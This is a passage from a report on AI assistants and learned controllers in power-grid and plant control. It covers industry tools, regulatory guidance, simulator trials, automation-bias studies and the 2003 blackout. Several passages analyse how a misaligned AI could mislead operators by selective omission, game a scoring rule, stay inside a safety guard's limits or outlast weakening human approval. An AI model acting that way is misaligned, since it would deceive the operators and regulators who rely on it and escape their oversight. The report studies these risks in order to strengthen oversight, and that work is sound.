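A serious fault can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes, and operators have to work out which of them matter. Slides from EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) present aLLarMa, an assistant for this job. An operator can ask in plain English for all the voltage alarms, for example, and get back a table, a diagram of the affected equipment and an explanation written by a language model. Operators can ask for more or less context depending on their experience.

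EPRI keeps aLLarMa's operational data separate from the language model and says that this design eliminates hallucinations (plausible but false output). The separation should stop the model from inventing an alarm in the table, but it is less clear how it would stop the model from explaining a real alarm incorrectly. In 2026 EPRI also added basic suggested actions to aLLarMa, which had previously only provided information. The tool is still a demonstration that anyone can try, and its early online version covers a single substation.

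The laboratory behind eGridGPT is working on the same problem. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents SEA-IT, an alarm tool that runs an AI model on the operator's premises. In the slides, Choi calls the human operator the "brain of the grid", which fits eGridGPT's advisory role.

EPRI's other assistant, Raphson, works further from the control room but may matter more. It is for engineers who study how a grid would behave under different conditions. An engineer sets an objective and approves a scope of work, and a group of language-model agents then runs the simulations and writes the report. The agents keep memories between sessions and can work in a loop, with each new agent starting from the files the last one left.

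One of these agents specialises in protection, and its listed tasks include checking that relays will operate in the right order and updating their settings. Raphson connects to simulation programs and databases rather than to the relays, so somebody else has to install the settings it recommends. EPRI describes the work on protection as current experiments. Relays limit the harm that a misbehaving AI in a control room could do, but they are a weaker safeguard if an AI of the same kind helped to choose their settings and the engineers who approved those settings checked only a sample.

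Researchers also hope to speed up scheduling. EPRI ran a competition from November 2025 to March 2026 in which AI programs used data from the Irish power system to decide which power stations should run. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, includes work on faster grid planning and operation. Both are research efforts, but they concern decisions that control rooms make every day.

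### Software that already acts on the grid

Some software does send instructions to equipment without a person considering each one. Most of it is conventional automation.

In Great Britain, control engineers used to send most dispatch instructions one at a time. This favoured large power stations, because instructing a hundred small batteries took far longer than instructing one gas plant. In December 2023 the grid operator, now called NESO, introduced software called the Open Balancing Platform. It works out instructions for many batteries and small generators together, and an engineer can send hundreds of them at once. Formally the software only recommends these instructions, but nobody can weigh hundreds of them separately in the time available, so the engineer is in effect approving the method and checking that the total looks sensible.

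In parts of France where wind and solar farms can overload the local lines, the transmission operator, RTE, has been installing automatic controllers. These can cut a wind farm's output or use a battery to absorb the excess without waiting for the national control room. They choose each action by using a model of the local network to calculate ahead, so engineers can read the rules and predict what a controller will do. Each controller also covers a limited area, which reduces the harm a mistake can do.

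Companies that control equipment in people's homes have a much wider reach. These aggregators combine thousands of batteries, electric cars or thermostats and sell their flexibility to the grid as if they were one power station. In a test on 29 July 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries in California, many of them from Tesla and Sunrun, supplied an average of 535 megawatts for two hours. The aggregators' platforms controlled the batteries, without the owners approving each action or the grid operator directing each battery.

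For comparison, each of the two reactors at Diablo Canyon, California's only working nuclear plant, produces about 1,100 megawatts. The N-1 rule requires CAISO to be able to lose one of them at any moment, so its preparations would have covered the sudden loss of everything those home batteries supplied. An aggregator with ten times as many batteries would exceed that margin, and no engineering rule limits the fleet a software platform can control to the size of the largest power station.

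China's two national grid companies have each introduced their own large AI model, China Southern Power Grid in 2023 and State Grid in 2024. In September 2025 the government set a target of more than five specialised models in deep use across the grid, power generation and other energy industries by 2027. That is a stronger official push than any in the United States or Europe. It is much less clear how much either company lets a model do on a live network without a dispatcher's approval, so China could be well ahead in the autonomy it gives AI, or it could only have announced more.

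### Learned controllers in plants

The clearest cases of learned software actively controlling equipment come from industrial sites. The Google cooling system that Sabien cited began in 2016 by making recommendations that staff carried out. In 2018 Google and DeepMind said the AI was now adjusting the cooling equipment directly. Staff had found the recommendations useful but said carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, and had asked whether they could get the same savings without the manual work.

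Within two years, Google stopped requiring people to approve its cooling AI's actions because the approvers found the task tedious, but operators kept other controls. Every five minutes, the AI used readings from thousands of sensors to choose actions, and the site's control system checked them against limits the operators had set. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time and return to the ordinary rules. This meant Google could quickly take back control of its cooling, though its electricity bill would rise.

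Some chemical plants also let AI control equipment directly. In March 2023 the Japanese company ENEOS Materials and its control-system supplier, Yokogawa, announced that a chemical plant had formally adopted a reinforcement-learning controller after a 35-day trial in 2022. The controller operates valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Yokogawa has since reported commissioning several such controllers at a gas plant owned by Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Each controller has a narrow job, and operators can usually shut the process down if something goes wrong.

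Plant owners may also acquire AI without setting out to buy it. According to CISA, some OT devices now come with AI built in, and some of these may need an internet connection to work. Certain modern PLCs run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. CISA expects suppliers to sell devices with AI that can engineer and modify controls. It advises owners to require in their contracts that suppliers disclose AI features and let the owner decide when to switch them on or off.

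The largest suppliers have put language models mainly into engineering software. Siemens, for example, sells an assistant that drafts PLC code for an engineer to check and install. This counts as recommending, but the installed code runs in the controller without the language model, so switching off the assistant would not remove it. If the owner had come to distrust the model, engineers would have to review years of its code, along with any relay settings it had drafted. Taking back control would then include this review, which could take much longer than disconnecting the AI.

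### Guidance without force

CISA and its eight partner agencies set out the fullest official position in December 2025. They wrote that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because it may be unreliable and can present invented information as fact. They also advised owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because AI may respond too slowly for a process with strict timing, and partly because a problem can escalate before operators are aware of it when AI controls equipment directly.

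The agencies did not rule out active control. Where an AI changes control logic, they recommended requiring a person to step in at certain points, such as when a safety threshold is crossed or a separate sensor gives a particular reading. They also wanted every process that uses AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and wanted owners to decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform to trigger that switch. Incident response plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. Someone worried about a misaligned AI gaining leverage would ask for much the same, although the agencies had malfunctions and hackers in mind.

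A fallback triggered by a performance threshold catches an AI that drifts or breaks, but it would not catch a misaligned AI that performs well until it has a reason not to. The guidance is more useful against such an AI where it does not depend on spotting a fault, such as in keeping the manual fallback in working order. CISA also recommends sending data out of the OT network to the AI instead of giving the AI standing access to the network. An AI that receives only exported data can still mislead people, but it cannot directly operate equipment such as valves.

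CISA also warned that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they would need if it failed. It recommends training and clear procedures, and notes that human oversight helps keep people in practice. All of the guidance is voluntary, and owners can ignore it without penalty. The agencies also noted that international technical standards for AI mostly address office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards OT requires. They were unsure whether methods for explaining a model's decisions would be adequate for this setting.

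In North America, the binding rules that most slow the adoption of AI in grid control rooms may be the cybersecurity standards that ERCOT mentioned, which are not about AI. They restrict where a utility can process sensitive grid data, which makes it hard to connect a cloud-based language model to an EMS. But SEA-IT runs on the operator's premises, and aLLarMa can run on a server or laptop without an internet connection. As the models that utilities can download and run themselves improve, this obstacle will disappear, even if no regulator has decided that AI is ready for the control room.

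### New York asks what its utilities use

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. Each utility must explain what it uses AI for and whether the model is classical machine learning or generative AI (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). The order covers electric, gas and water companies (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).

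Modest uses of AI prompted the order. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Regulators worried about customers' privacy and models that make things up. But Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service described AI in critical infrastructure as a threat that had not existed a few years earlier, and the phrase "growing dependency" in Walton's headline is close to this report's concern about leverage.

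The reporting order gives regulators a list they previously lacked of how utilities use AI, and a second list six months later will show how fast those uses are changing. The order does not restrict what utilities do. It also leaves out the most important control room in the state, that of the New York Independent System Operator, which balances the whole of New York's grid and is regulated by FERC rather than the state commission.

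### What Europe's high-risk rules would cover

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on human control. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating. These systems must keep logs and be designed so that people can override or stop them. The people overseeing them must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the AI. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027.

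Even then, they may not cover an AI that runs a grid. The Act's preamble describes a safety component as something that directly protects infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but is not necessary for the system to function, such as a water pressure monitor. A grid can't function without dispatch, so on a literal reading, an AI that dispatches every power station in a country might not be high-risk, even though an AI that monitors water pressure would be. A regulator could argue that a dispatch AI also protects the grid from overloads, and a court might agree. It would be better to settle the question before a utility comes to depend on such a system.

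### Suppliers and models in common

Christiano's correlated automation failure requires many systems to fail together, so it matters how many operators rely on the same software. Operators already shared suppliers before language models. A handful of companies, including Siemens, GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy, supply much of the world's EMS software, and a similarly small group supplies the control systems in process plants.

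Competing vendors also rely on the same language models. Siemens, ABB and Schneider Electric all built the industrial assistants they announced from 2023 onwards on Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. A cautious buyer might choose different vendors for the sake of variety and still get assistants that use one developer's models. EPRI, by contrast, designed Raphson to work with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a model on the engineer's own computer, so a utility can change models without changing the rest of the software.

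A choice of models does not guarantee variety, because every utility might choose whichever is best that year. If many utilities use one company's cloud service, they all lose the assistant at once when the service fails, though each still has its EMS and its staff. Utilities that run their own copies of the model avoid this problem, but the copies have identical weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves). If training left the model misaligned, every copy is misaligned, so running a local copy does little to protect a utility from Christiano's scenario.

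Nobody appears to have counted how many control rooms and plants use each model. CISA advises owners to ask suppliers which AI components their products contain and where the models run. If owners did so and regulators collected the answers, regulators could see how much the sector relies on the same few models. For now, shared models are mostly used to write, search and explain, so a flaw in one would produce bad advice at many sites rather than simultaneous blackouts.

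### Whether the operator still decides

Officially, institutions still keep people in charge and have not endorsed more autonomy for AI. The language-model tools that EPRI and Choi presented in 2026 provide information or recommendations. NERC wants the operator to have the final say, and nine government agencies have advised against letting language models make safety decisions.

The reasons operators give for holding back are less reassuring, because money and time can fix incomplete data, untrained staff, high costs and awkward cloud rules. Operators who are waiting for the tools to be ready will adopt them once they are. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) describes a survey of 110 experts that led to a call for grid operators to change their research and development so that AI can advance faster while testing stays rigorous. ERCOT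 has already written that AI-driven automation could reduce manual errors and improve real-time control.

There is also some evidence that human approval becomes less thorough under ordinary work pressure. Google's staff asked to stop having to give it, British engineers approve hundreds of instructions with one action, and CAISO's time savings depend on people reading less. Each change was reasonable and probably improved the service. None involved a language model controlling a transmission grid, and both Google and NESO kept a person who could intervene. But these cases show how people can go from judging each action to supervising a process without anyone giving up the principle that people are in charge.

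The line between software that advises and software that acts seems to be real in the control rooms of large grids, where a mistake could black out millions of people and operators answer to a regulator. It has largely disappeared where a single mistake does little harm, as in home batteries, cooling systems and individual units of a chemical plant. Most of the software acting there follows rules that engineers can read. The few learned controllers have narrow tasks, and their owners can still operate without them.

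A regulator would learn the most by asking an operator how often staff reject the software's recommendations and what happened afterwards. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the recommendations are excellent or that nobody is checking them. Inserting a few deliberately wrong recommendations in a simulator or a training shift would show which is true.

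## What trials of AI controllers have found

Learned controllers have been used very little in real control rooms, so nearly all the evidence on how well they perform comes from simulators. Their performance matters for leverage because nobody would come to depend on a controller that keeps causing blackouts. The best learned controllers are now close to perfect on small test grids, but they fail much more often on larger ones, where hand-written software still does very well.

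### How the power-network competitions work

The French transmission operator, RTE, started a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that this rules out training on a physical grid. Entrants therefore use a simulator called Grid2Op. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest, which drew more than 300 participants.

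An entrant's program runs a simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps. At each step it receives the flow on every line, each generator's output and each customer's consumption. It can change generators' output, which is expensive, or rearrange the connections inside a substation, which costs almost nothing. The lines at a substation meet at metal bars called busbars. Moving a line from one busbar to another changes the paths power can take, which can relieve an overload without paying a generator to change its output. Choosing a switching action is difficult because more than 70,000 are available at every step.

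Each line's loading is ρ = |I| / I_max, where I is the current and I_max is the most the line can safely carry. If ρ stays above 1 for too long, the simulator disconnects the line, which can set off a cascading failure. The run ends as soon as any customer loses supply. In one of the two tracks, an automated opponent also disconnects heavily loaded lines at random times.

The organisers scored each week on a scale from −100 to 100. A program that caused an immediate blackout got −100, one that did only as well as leaving the grid alone got 0, and one that lasted the week got 80. The last 20 points were for cutting operating costs, and no entrant won any of them. The final score was the average over 24 weeks that the entrants had not seen.

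A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won both tracks. It cut the list of actions to 1,000, then trained a neural network to choose among them, using an evolutionary method that varies the network's weights and keeps the versions that do well. The reward was how long the grid kept running. The program scored 59.26 on the track with the opponent and 51.06 on the track that varied the share of renewable power. Second place on the renewable power track, with 49.32, went to a program that used no machine learning. It simulated actions from a fixed list of 200 and chose a good one.

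The top ten programs on both tracks all simulated their actions before taking them, including those that used reinforcement learning. Marot and colleagues concluded that the entrants did not fully trust what their neural networks had learned. Even with simulation, the leading programs failed to finish nine of the 24 weeks in the track with the opponent, nearly all of them in winter, when demand is higher.

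### Small grids and large ones

Learned controllers have improved a lot since then. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) tested several on a grid with 14 substations, over runs of 8,064 steps (four weeks). With no controller, the grid kept running for 10.5 per cent of that time. The best controller kept it running for 98.4 per cent. It was modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. A controller trained with an older method kept the grid running for only 1.1 per cent of the time, about a tenth as long as with no controller.

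The choice of reward made a large difference. The best result came from a reward based only on whether the grid survived, while one that combined several objectives peaked at about 56 per cent. This matches the Baidu team's experience. A control room's real aims, which include cost, fairness between customers and wear on equipment, may therefore be hard to train for directly.

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, show what happens as the grid gets bigger. Their controller uses one neural network to predict how risky each action would be and a second to choose among the safest. They compared it with a standard reinforcement-learning method and with random choices, on five unseen weeks for each grid. Converted from steps into hours, the average survival times out of a possible 168 hours were:

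| Controller | 14 substations | 36 substations | 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 140 | 116 | 9 |
| Dogoulis and Cordy's controller | 168 | 148 | 36 |

Size is only one of the reasons the largest grid is harder. For example, an opponent can disconnect three lines at once. Dogoulis and Cordy also limited their controller to one switching action at a time, though the rules permit several. A specialised controller built for that grid lasted 60 hours. Still, a transmission operator could not consider a system that blacks out the grid after a day and a half, and real transmission networks have thousands of nodes.

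The most impressive recent result on a 118-bus grid came from a program with no learned decision rule. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the program, which completed 189 of 208 scenarios in this year's contest. It uses standard approximations to shortlist promising actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and takes the one with the lowest cost. Unlike Dogoulis and Cordy's controller, it could also adjust generators, batteries and renewable output, so the comparison is loose. But these trials have not yet shown that learned controllers are enough better at switching on a large grid for operators to hand decisions to them. A utility has less reason to rely on a learned controller if a program with rules its engineers can read does as well.

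### A better score without a safer grid

Krame Kadurha and colleagues also exploited a quirk in the contest. The simulated opponent cancels its attack on a region if any of the lines it might attack there is already out of service. Their program therefore keeps one such line in each region switched off whenever the grid can spare it. They disclose this and evaluate it separately from the rest of the controller.

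On a real grid, storms and equipment faults can still occur when a line is already out, so switching off a healthy line would usually just use up some of the margin that the N-1 rule protects. People found this trick by reading the rules, but a learning system that optimised the same score could find it by trial and error, and its designers might see only that the score had gone up. The system would be pursuing the goal it was given, not a hidden one, in a simulator that rewarded the wrong thing.

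*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes milder problems from the first contest. One program switched back and forth erratically when the grid was heavily loaded and may have caused some of the overloads itself. A controller's arrangement of the grid could also drift steadily away from the standard one. An operator who removes such a controller to take back control inherits a configuration that no person chose and that the procedures may not cover. The top teams in 2020 reduced this drift by programming their controllers to return to the original layout whenever possible, and a utility could require this of any controller it uses.

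### Language models with engineering tools

Language-model agents in these trials instead run the studies that engineers use to decide what to do, and most cannot act on the grid. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a system from Argonne, a US national laboratory. A user types a request such as "solve the 118-bus case". One agent plans the work and passes it to others, which call conventional software to find the cheapest safe dispatch or to test the effect of losing each line. The language model then explains the results. Its instructions forbid it to make up numbers, and the program checks every result against a fixed format before the model can use it.

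GridMind succeeded every time at the dispatch problem on the 118-bus grid with all six language models that Jin and colleagues tried. They also asked for the five lines whose loss would be most serious. Five of the models gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137 per cent. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, listed one different line and reported a worst overload of 165 per cent. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer for this task, but if GPT-5 Mini was right, the other five models missed the most serious outage.

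In the paper's worked example, the solver reported that it had found a solution, but the generators in it produced 3,868 megawatts for a load of 4,242 megawatts, which is physically impossible without another source. The agent noticed the gap, suggested that it was probably an accounting error, and listed things to check, as a good junior engineer would. But it still described the solution as good, and a hurried reader could have accepted it on that basis.

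Argonne National Laboratory's feature article *GridMind* presents the system of that name as a co-pilot that supports operators and does not replace them. eGridGPT has the same advisory role. In Choi and colleagues' preliminary case study, its language model only had to match equipment names between two models of the same grid, one for operations and one for planning. It did this well enough that a simulated disturbance looked much the same in both. The task is tedious and worth automating, but success at it is little evidence of how well the language model would advise operators in an emergency.

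*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested AI agents on 41 kinds of power-engineering problem, including relay settings, fault currents and restoring supply, and used a program to check each answer against the physics. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave workable answers to all 41 fresh problems, and another commercial agent got all 41 exactly right. On one problem, three agents' answers matched each other but not the checker's, and the mistake was in the checker. Smaller models did much worse, and one reported a fault current a thousand times too small.

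These were compact problems with all the data supplied. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 a search problem instead. On a 39-bus grid with 46 lines and transformers, there are 1,035 ways to lose two of them at once. The agent had to find the 20 worst but could simulate only 80. It found 30 per cent of the worst cases on average, with large variation between runs. A one-line rule of checking the pairs carrying the most power found 52 per cent, and picking at random found 8 per cent. The agents could also adjust generators in advance to reduce the harm, but none of the four language models tested tried to.

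Other agents do take that second step. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes one that disconnects a line in a simulation, finds the voltage too high at two points, lowers the settings of some generators and reruns the calculation to confirm that the problem is gone. Work that draws on many documents is harder. In *PowerBench*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested models on power-industry tasks where each step depends on evidence found in the previous one, and the best model got 74.2 per cent right. These scores will probably rise quickly as models improve, but deployment may take longer. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes it as still challenging at real transmission operators.

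GridMind takes its figures from trusted solvers, the main defence against made-up numbers, so an operator can believe each one. But the language model decides which cases to run and which results to mention, so an agent can seriously mislead an operator with correct numbers by leaving out the outage that matters. GPT-5.5 did this because it searched poorly. A misaligned agent could do it on purpose and leave much the same record.

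### Cooling plants and a distillation column

Trials on real equipment have been fewer and narrower in scope. After Google's AI began controlling cooling in its data centres, DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tried reinforcement learning in other organisations' buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other, well below the savings in Google's own data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that commercial buildings are harder because demand shifts as people come and go and the controller must coordinate several chillers.

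That survey also does not count Google's data-centre system as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning. The system may have combined a learned predictor with an ordinary optimiser, although *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes it as reinforcement learning. The difference matters somewhat in practice because engineers can compare a predictor's forecasts with actual results every five minutes, whereas a network that only outputs actions gives them less to check.

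The most thorough preparation was for the chemical plant mentioned earlier. According to Yokogawa (2022), rain or snow could upset the distillation column so quickly that conventional automation could not keep it stable, and experienced operators had to set the valves themselves. The project took 18 months. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the controller in it. They then checked the controller against live data and past operating records, including records of times when things had gone wrong. Veteran operators also judged whether its instructions made sense. The engineers connected it to the valves only after these checks.

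During the 35-day trial, people only watched the AI run the column. Yokogawa reports that everything the column produced met the specification, so the AI could clearly do the job. But Yokogawa gives no figures from a comparable period of manual control, so it is unclear how much better the AI was than the operators. The plant has kept using it since, and Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the controller as an ordinary part of operations there. The plant's owner at the time of the trial said its skilled workers were ageing and it lacked people to replace them. A company in that situation might come to depend on an AI without planning to.

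### Safeguards beyond the AI's control

In the chemical plant, the existing interlocks and emergency shutdown system stayed in place, and the company had a plan in case the AI malfunctioned. An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold, even if the controller commands it. In the cooling trials, the AI only chose set points, and the building's ordinary controllers worked to reach them. The competition simulator also limits the controller. It disconnects overloaded lines by its own rules, and this year's contest allows at most one substation change and one line operation per region at each step.

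These safeguards differ in how much they rely on the AI. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the cooling agent returned control to the building's normal program when it could find no safe action. That works if the agent's estimate of safety is honest and accurate, whereas an interlock doesn't depend on that estimate. Instructions in a prompt, such as GridMind's rule against making up numbers, are weaker than both. Trashchenkov kept his benchmark's answers physically out of the agents' reach because nothing would have compelled an agent to obey a written instruction not to look.

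*GridAnchor* (November 2026) describes a simulated power network run by several AI agents, into which researchers injected errors over 16 test days. With no check, the system carried out an average of 37.7 mistaken actions per run, although few of them pushed the voltage out of its permitted range. With an outside guard that tested each action first, it carried out none. A simpler safety filter also prevented every voltage violation, but it wasted more renewable power and could not show the operator which agent was at fault.

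A guard of this kind checks what an action would do, regardless of the reason for it, so it should work against a misaligned agent as well as a confused one. However, the researchers chose the errors it was tested on. An agent that knew the guard's limits could stay just inside them and still do harm through a long series of permitted actions. The guard also has to be out of the agent's reach, like a plant's safety instrumented system.

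### People as the check

Most proposals for AI in control rooms rely on an operator who approves each action. Psychologists have studied people in this position for decades, mostly in aircraft and vehicle simulators. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges during a simulated flight. Students working without help responded correctly to 97 per cent of important events. Others had a computer aid that was usually right, and they caught only 59 per cent of the events it failed to mention. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, they usually followed it, even though accurate gauges in front of them showed the mistake. Psychologists call this over-reliance on a computer aid automation bias.

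Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found in 1993 that people miss more of an automatic system's failures when its reliability is constant. Their volunteers flew a simulator and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. They detected 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant. The effect largely disappeared when they only had to watch the engines, but grid operators usually have plenty of other work.

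A person who notices the failure then has to take over. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), using navigation decisions for a car journey. After an expert system failed, people who had let it make all the decisions took longer to decide for themselves. They had seen the same information as the others but understood it less well. People who had kept some part in the decisions did better.

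Evidence from control rooms is thin. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) designed a study in which grid operators deal with threatened equipment failures, with advice from a neural network. The study measured how long operators took, how much they changed on the grid, how far they trusted the tool, and how hard they were working, judged partly from small variations in heart rate. The design is sensible, but it was tried on only one person. The paper also cites work by Onnasch and colleagues showing that errors in automation do the most harm where the most work is automated. Trained operators may well be more sceptical than students, but they also have far more experience of software that works, which could make them more trusting.

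Human approval is likely to become a weaker check over time, even with conscientious staff. Suppose an AI makes 200 recommendations a day and one a month is harmful, which is one in 6,000. An operator who wrongly rejects just 1 per cent of the good ones will make 60 mistaken rejections a month and, at best, one correct one. Control room staff will learn that overruling the AI is nearly always a mistake. The effect would be even stronger with a misaligned AI that behaved perfectly for years, since people in the 1993 experiment were worst at monitoring the system that was consistently reliable.

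Operator approval therefore protects reasonably well against frequent, visible errors but poorly against a rare, deliberate act. It should work better if an operator faces a few important decisions a day instead of hundreds, and has a separate tool for checking them. Parasuraman's result suggests that people stay alert when they expect failures, which gives some support for planting wrong recommendations during training shifts.

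### What the trials leave untested

The competitions end each run when the first customer loses supply, which is the moment that matters most for leverage. No program has therefore had to cut off one town to save a region, as real operators sometimes must, or restart a grid after a blackout. The simulator also calculates a steady state every five minutes, so it leaves out the seconds in which frequency falls and relays act.

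All of these trials measure how well a system pursues the goal its designers gave it, so neither a high score nor years of good service can show whether an AI has a hidden goal. Researchers could learn more from a test that none of the grid trials described here included, in which one team trains a controller with a hidden goal and a second team tries to find that goal before the controller acts on it.

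The trials also do not measure how dependent operators become on the AI. The 35-day run at the chemical plant was long for a trial, but people do not forget how to run a column in 35 days. The years of routine use since then are more relevant, and the plant could measure their effect with a simple test. Its operators could switch the AI off for a week, without much warning, and record how long they took to get the column steady again and how much product they lost. A utility that adopted a learned controller could run the same test every year, starting early, before anyone was afraid of what it would show.

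## What blackout investigations show about speed and spread

Official blackout investigations cover the part of a failure that the power-network contests leave out. Investigators use recordings from relays, power stations and control rooms to work out, often to a fraction of a second, how a local fault left millions of people without power. Three of the best-documented events are the North American blackout of 2003, the near-collapse of the Texas grid in 2021 and the blackout in Spain and Portugal in 2025. None involved a misaligned AI, but they show that a control room can do very little once a fast cascade has started, and that much depends on what it decides beforehand.

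### How a local fault spreads

When a power line disconnects, the lines that take over its load heat up and sag. If one touches a tree, it short-circuits and disconnects too, and the remaining lines carry even more. Overloads can take a while to spread this way. In Ohio in 2003, one line carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it failed.

Relays can make a blackout spread much faster. The most common relay on transmission lines divides the voltage by the current to get the apparent impedance. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result normally means a fault. But the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force explained that a badly overloaded line in an area of low voltage gives a similar result, so the relay may disconnect a line that has no fault.

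Voltage can also run out of control. In a voltage collapse, low voltage reduces the reactive power that capacitors and lines supply, which lowers the voltage further, until equipment begins to disconnect. High voltage can likewise lead to even higher voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a transmission line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power but absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current, so a lightly loaded line produces more than it absorbs and pushes the voltage up. If high voltage makes a power station disconnect, the lines that carried its output become more lightly loaded and the voltage rises again. If the station was absorbing reactive power, losing that absorption raises the voltage further.

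Generators disconnect to protect themselves because the wrong frequency or voltage can wreck an expensive machine, but each disconnection worsens the power shortage for the rest of the grid. In the 2003 blackout, at least 508 generating units at 265 power plants shut down, about 84 per cent of them after the region had broken into islands that each needed their own generation. The U.S.-Canada investigators thought some units had shut down in conditions that did not justify it. However, a generator that disconnects in time stays in good condition to help restart the grid later.

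### How fast frequency can fall

A sudden loss of generation makes the frequency fall, and the speed of the fall determines how long anyone has to respond. It depends on the inertia constant, H. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) defines this as the energy stored in a spinning machine at its normal speed, divided by the machine's capacity. If H is 3 seconds for a whole grid, its spinning machines hold enough energy to supply their full capacity for 3 seconds. For a grid of capacity S and nominal frequency f₀ that loses an amount of power P, the initial rate of fall is:

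rate = (P × f₀) / (2 × H × S)

The factor of 2 arises because stored energy varies with the square of speed, so a 1 per cent drop in speed releases about 2 per cent of the energy.

Suppose a 50-hertz grid with 25 gigawatts of capacity and an inertia constant of 3 seconds loses 2.5 gigawatts of generation. Its frequency falls at (2.5 × 50) / (2 × 3 × 25), or about 0.83 hertz per second. If nothing responds, the frequency reaches 49 hertz in about 1.2 seconds and 47.5 hertz in 3 seconds. With half as much rotating mass, it would reach those levels in half the time.

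Those values are dangerous for a grid. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, studied what would happen if the continental grid split apart. Its *Project Inertia Phase II* (2023) treats a frequency outside 47.5 to 51.5 hertz as a possible cause of total blackout, and uses 1 hertz per second as its yardstick for the initial rate of change. A real grid would usually do somewhat better than the example, because governors raise generators' output and motors draw less power as they slow down. A connection to a larger grid helps much more, because all the machines on both sides share the loss.

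An operator can do nothing useful in 1.2 seconds. SCADA readings arrive only every few seconds, so the frequency could pass 49 hertz before the control room screens change. An AI that relied on the same readings would also react too late, however quickly it could think. To react in time, it would need much faster measurements and permission to act without approval.

The outcome therefore depends on governors and automatic load shedding. Under the North American rules of 2004, relays generally cut off the first block of customers at 59.3 hertz and more blocks if the frequency kept falling. They cut off the last block just above 57.5 hertz, the frequency at which generators start to disconnect to avoid damage. In total, the relays could disconnect at least 25 to 30 per cent of demand. In the worked example, shedding 2.5 gigawatts of demand would restore the balance and stop the frequency from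 falling.

Some areas also shed load when the local voltage drops to about 90 per cent of normal. This is usually slower, with a delay of several seconds, and was optional in 2004.

Britain had a comparatively mild case in August 2019, when a frequency disturbance cut off more than a million customers for nearly an hour, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). The rest of the country kept its power. The customers who lost supply had not caused the disturbance, but without load shedding many more might have lost power too.

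### The United States and Canada, 14 August 2003

At 15:05 on August 14, 2003, the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio, could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. By 16:06 it was too late to stop the blackout. For most of that hour, FirstEnergy, the utility that ran this part of the grid, did not know how serious the situation was.

FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed shortly after 14:14. It stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. The server that ran it failed at 14:41 and the backup at 14:54. IT staff were working on the computers, but for more than an hour nobody in the control room understood that the alarms had stopped. The rest of the energy management system still collected accurate measurements, and the operators could have searched its screens by hand if they had known they needed to. They took the lack of alarms to mean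 that the grid was healthy and discounted telephone warnings from other companies.

MISO, the reliability coordinator for the area, should have been able to help. One of its analysts had turned off the automatic runs of its grid-estimation software to fix a data problem, then forgotten to turn them back on before going to lunch. A second data problem then prevented the software from finding a solution. MISO's early-warning tools were effectively out of use from 12:15 until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

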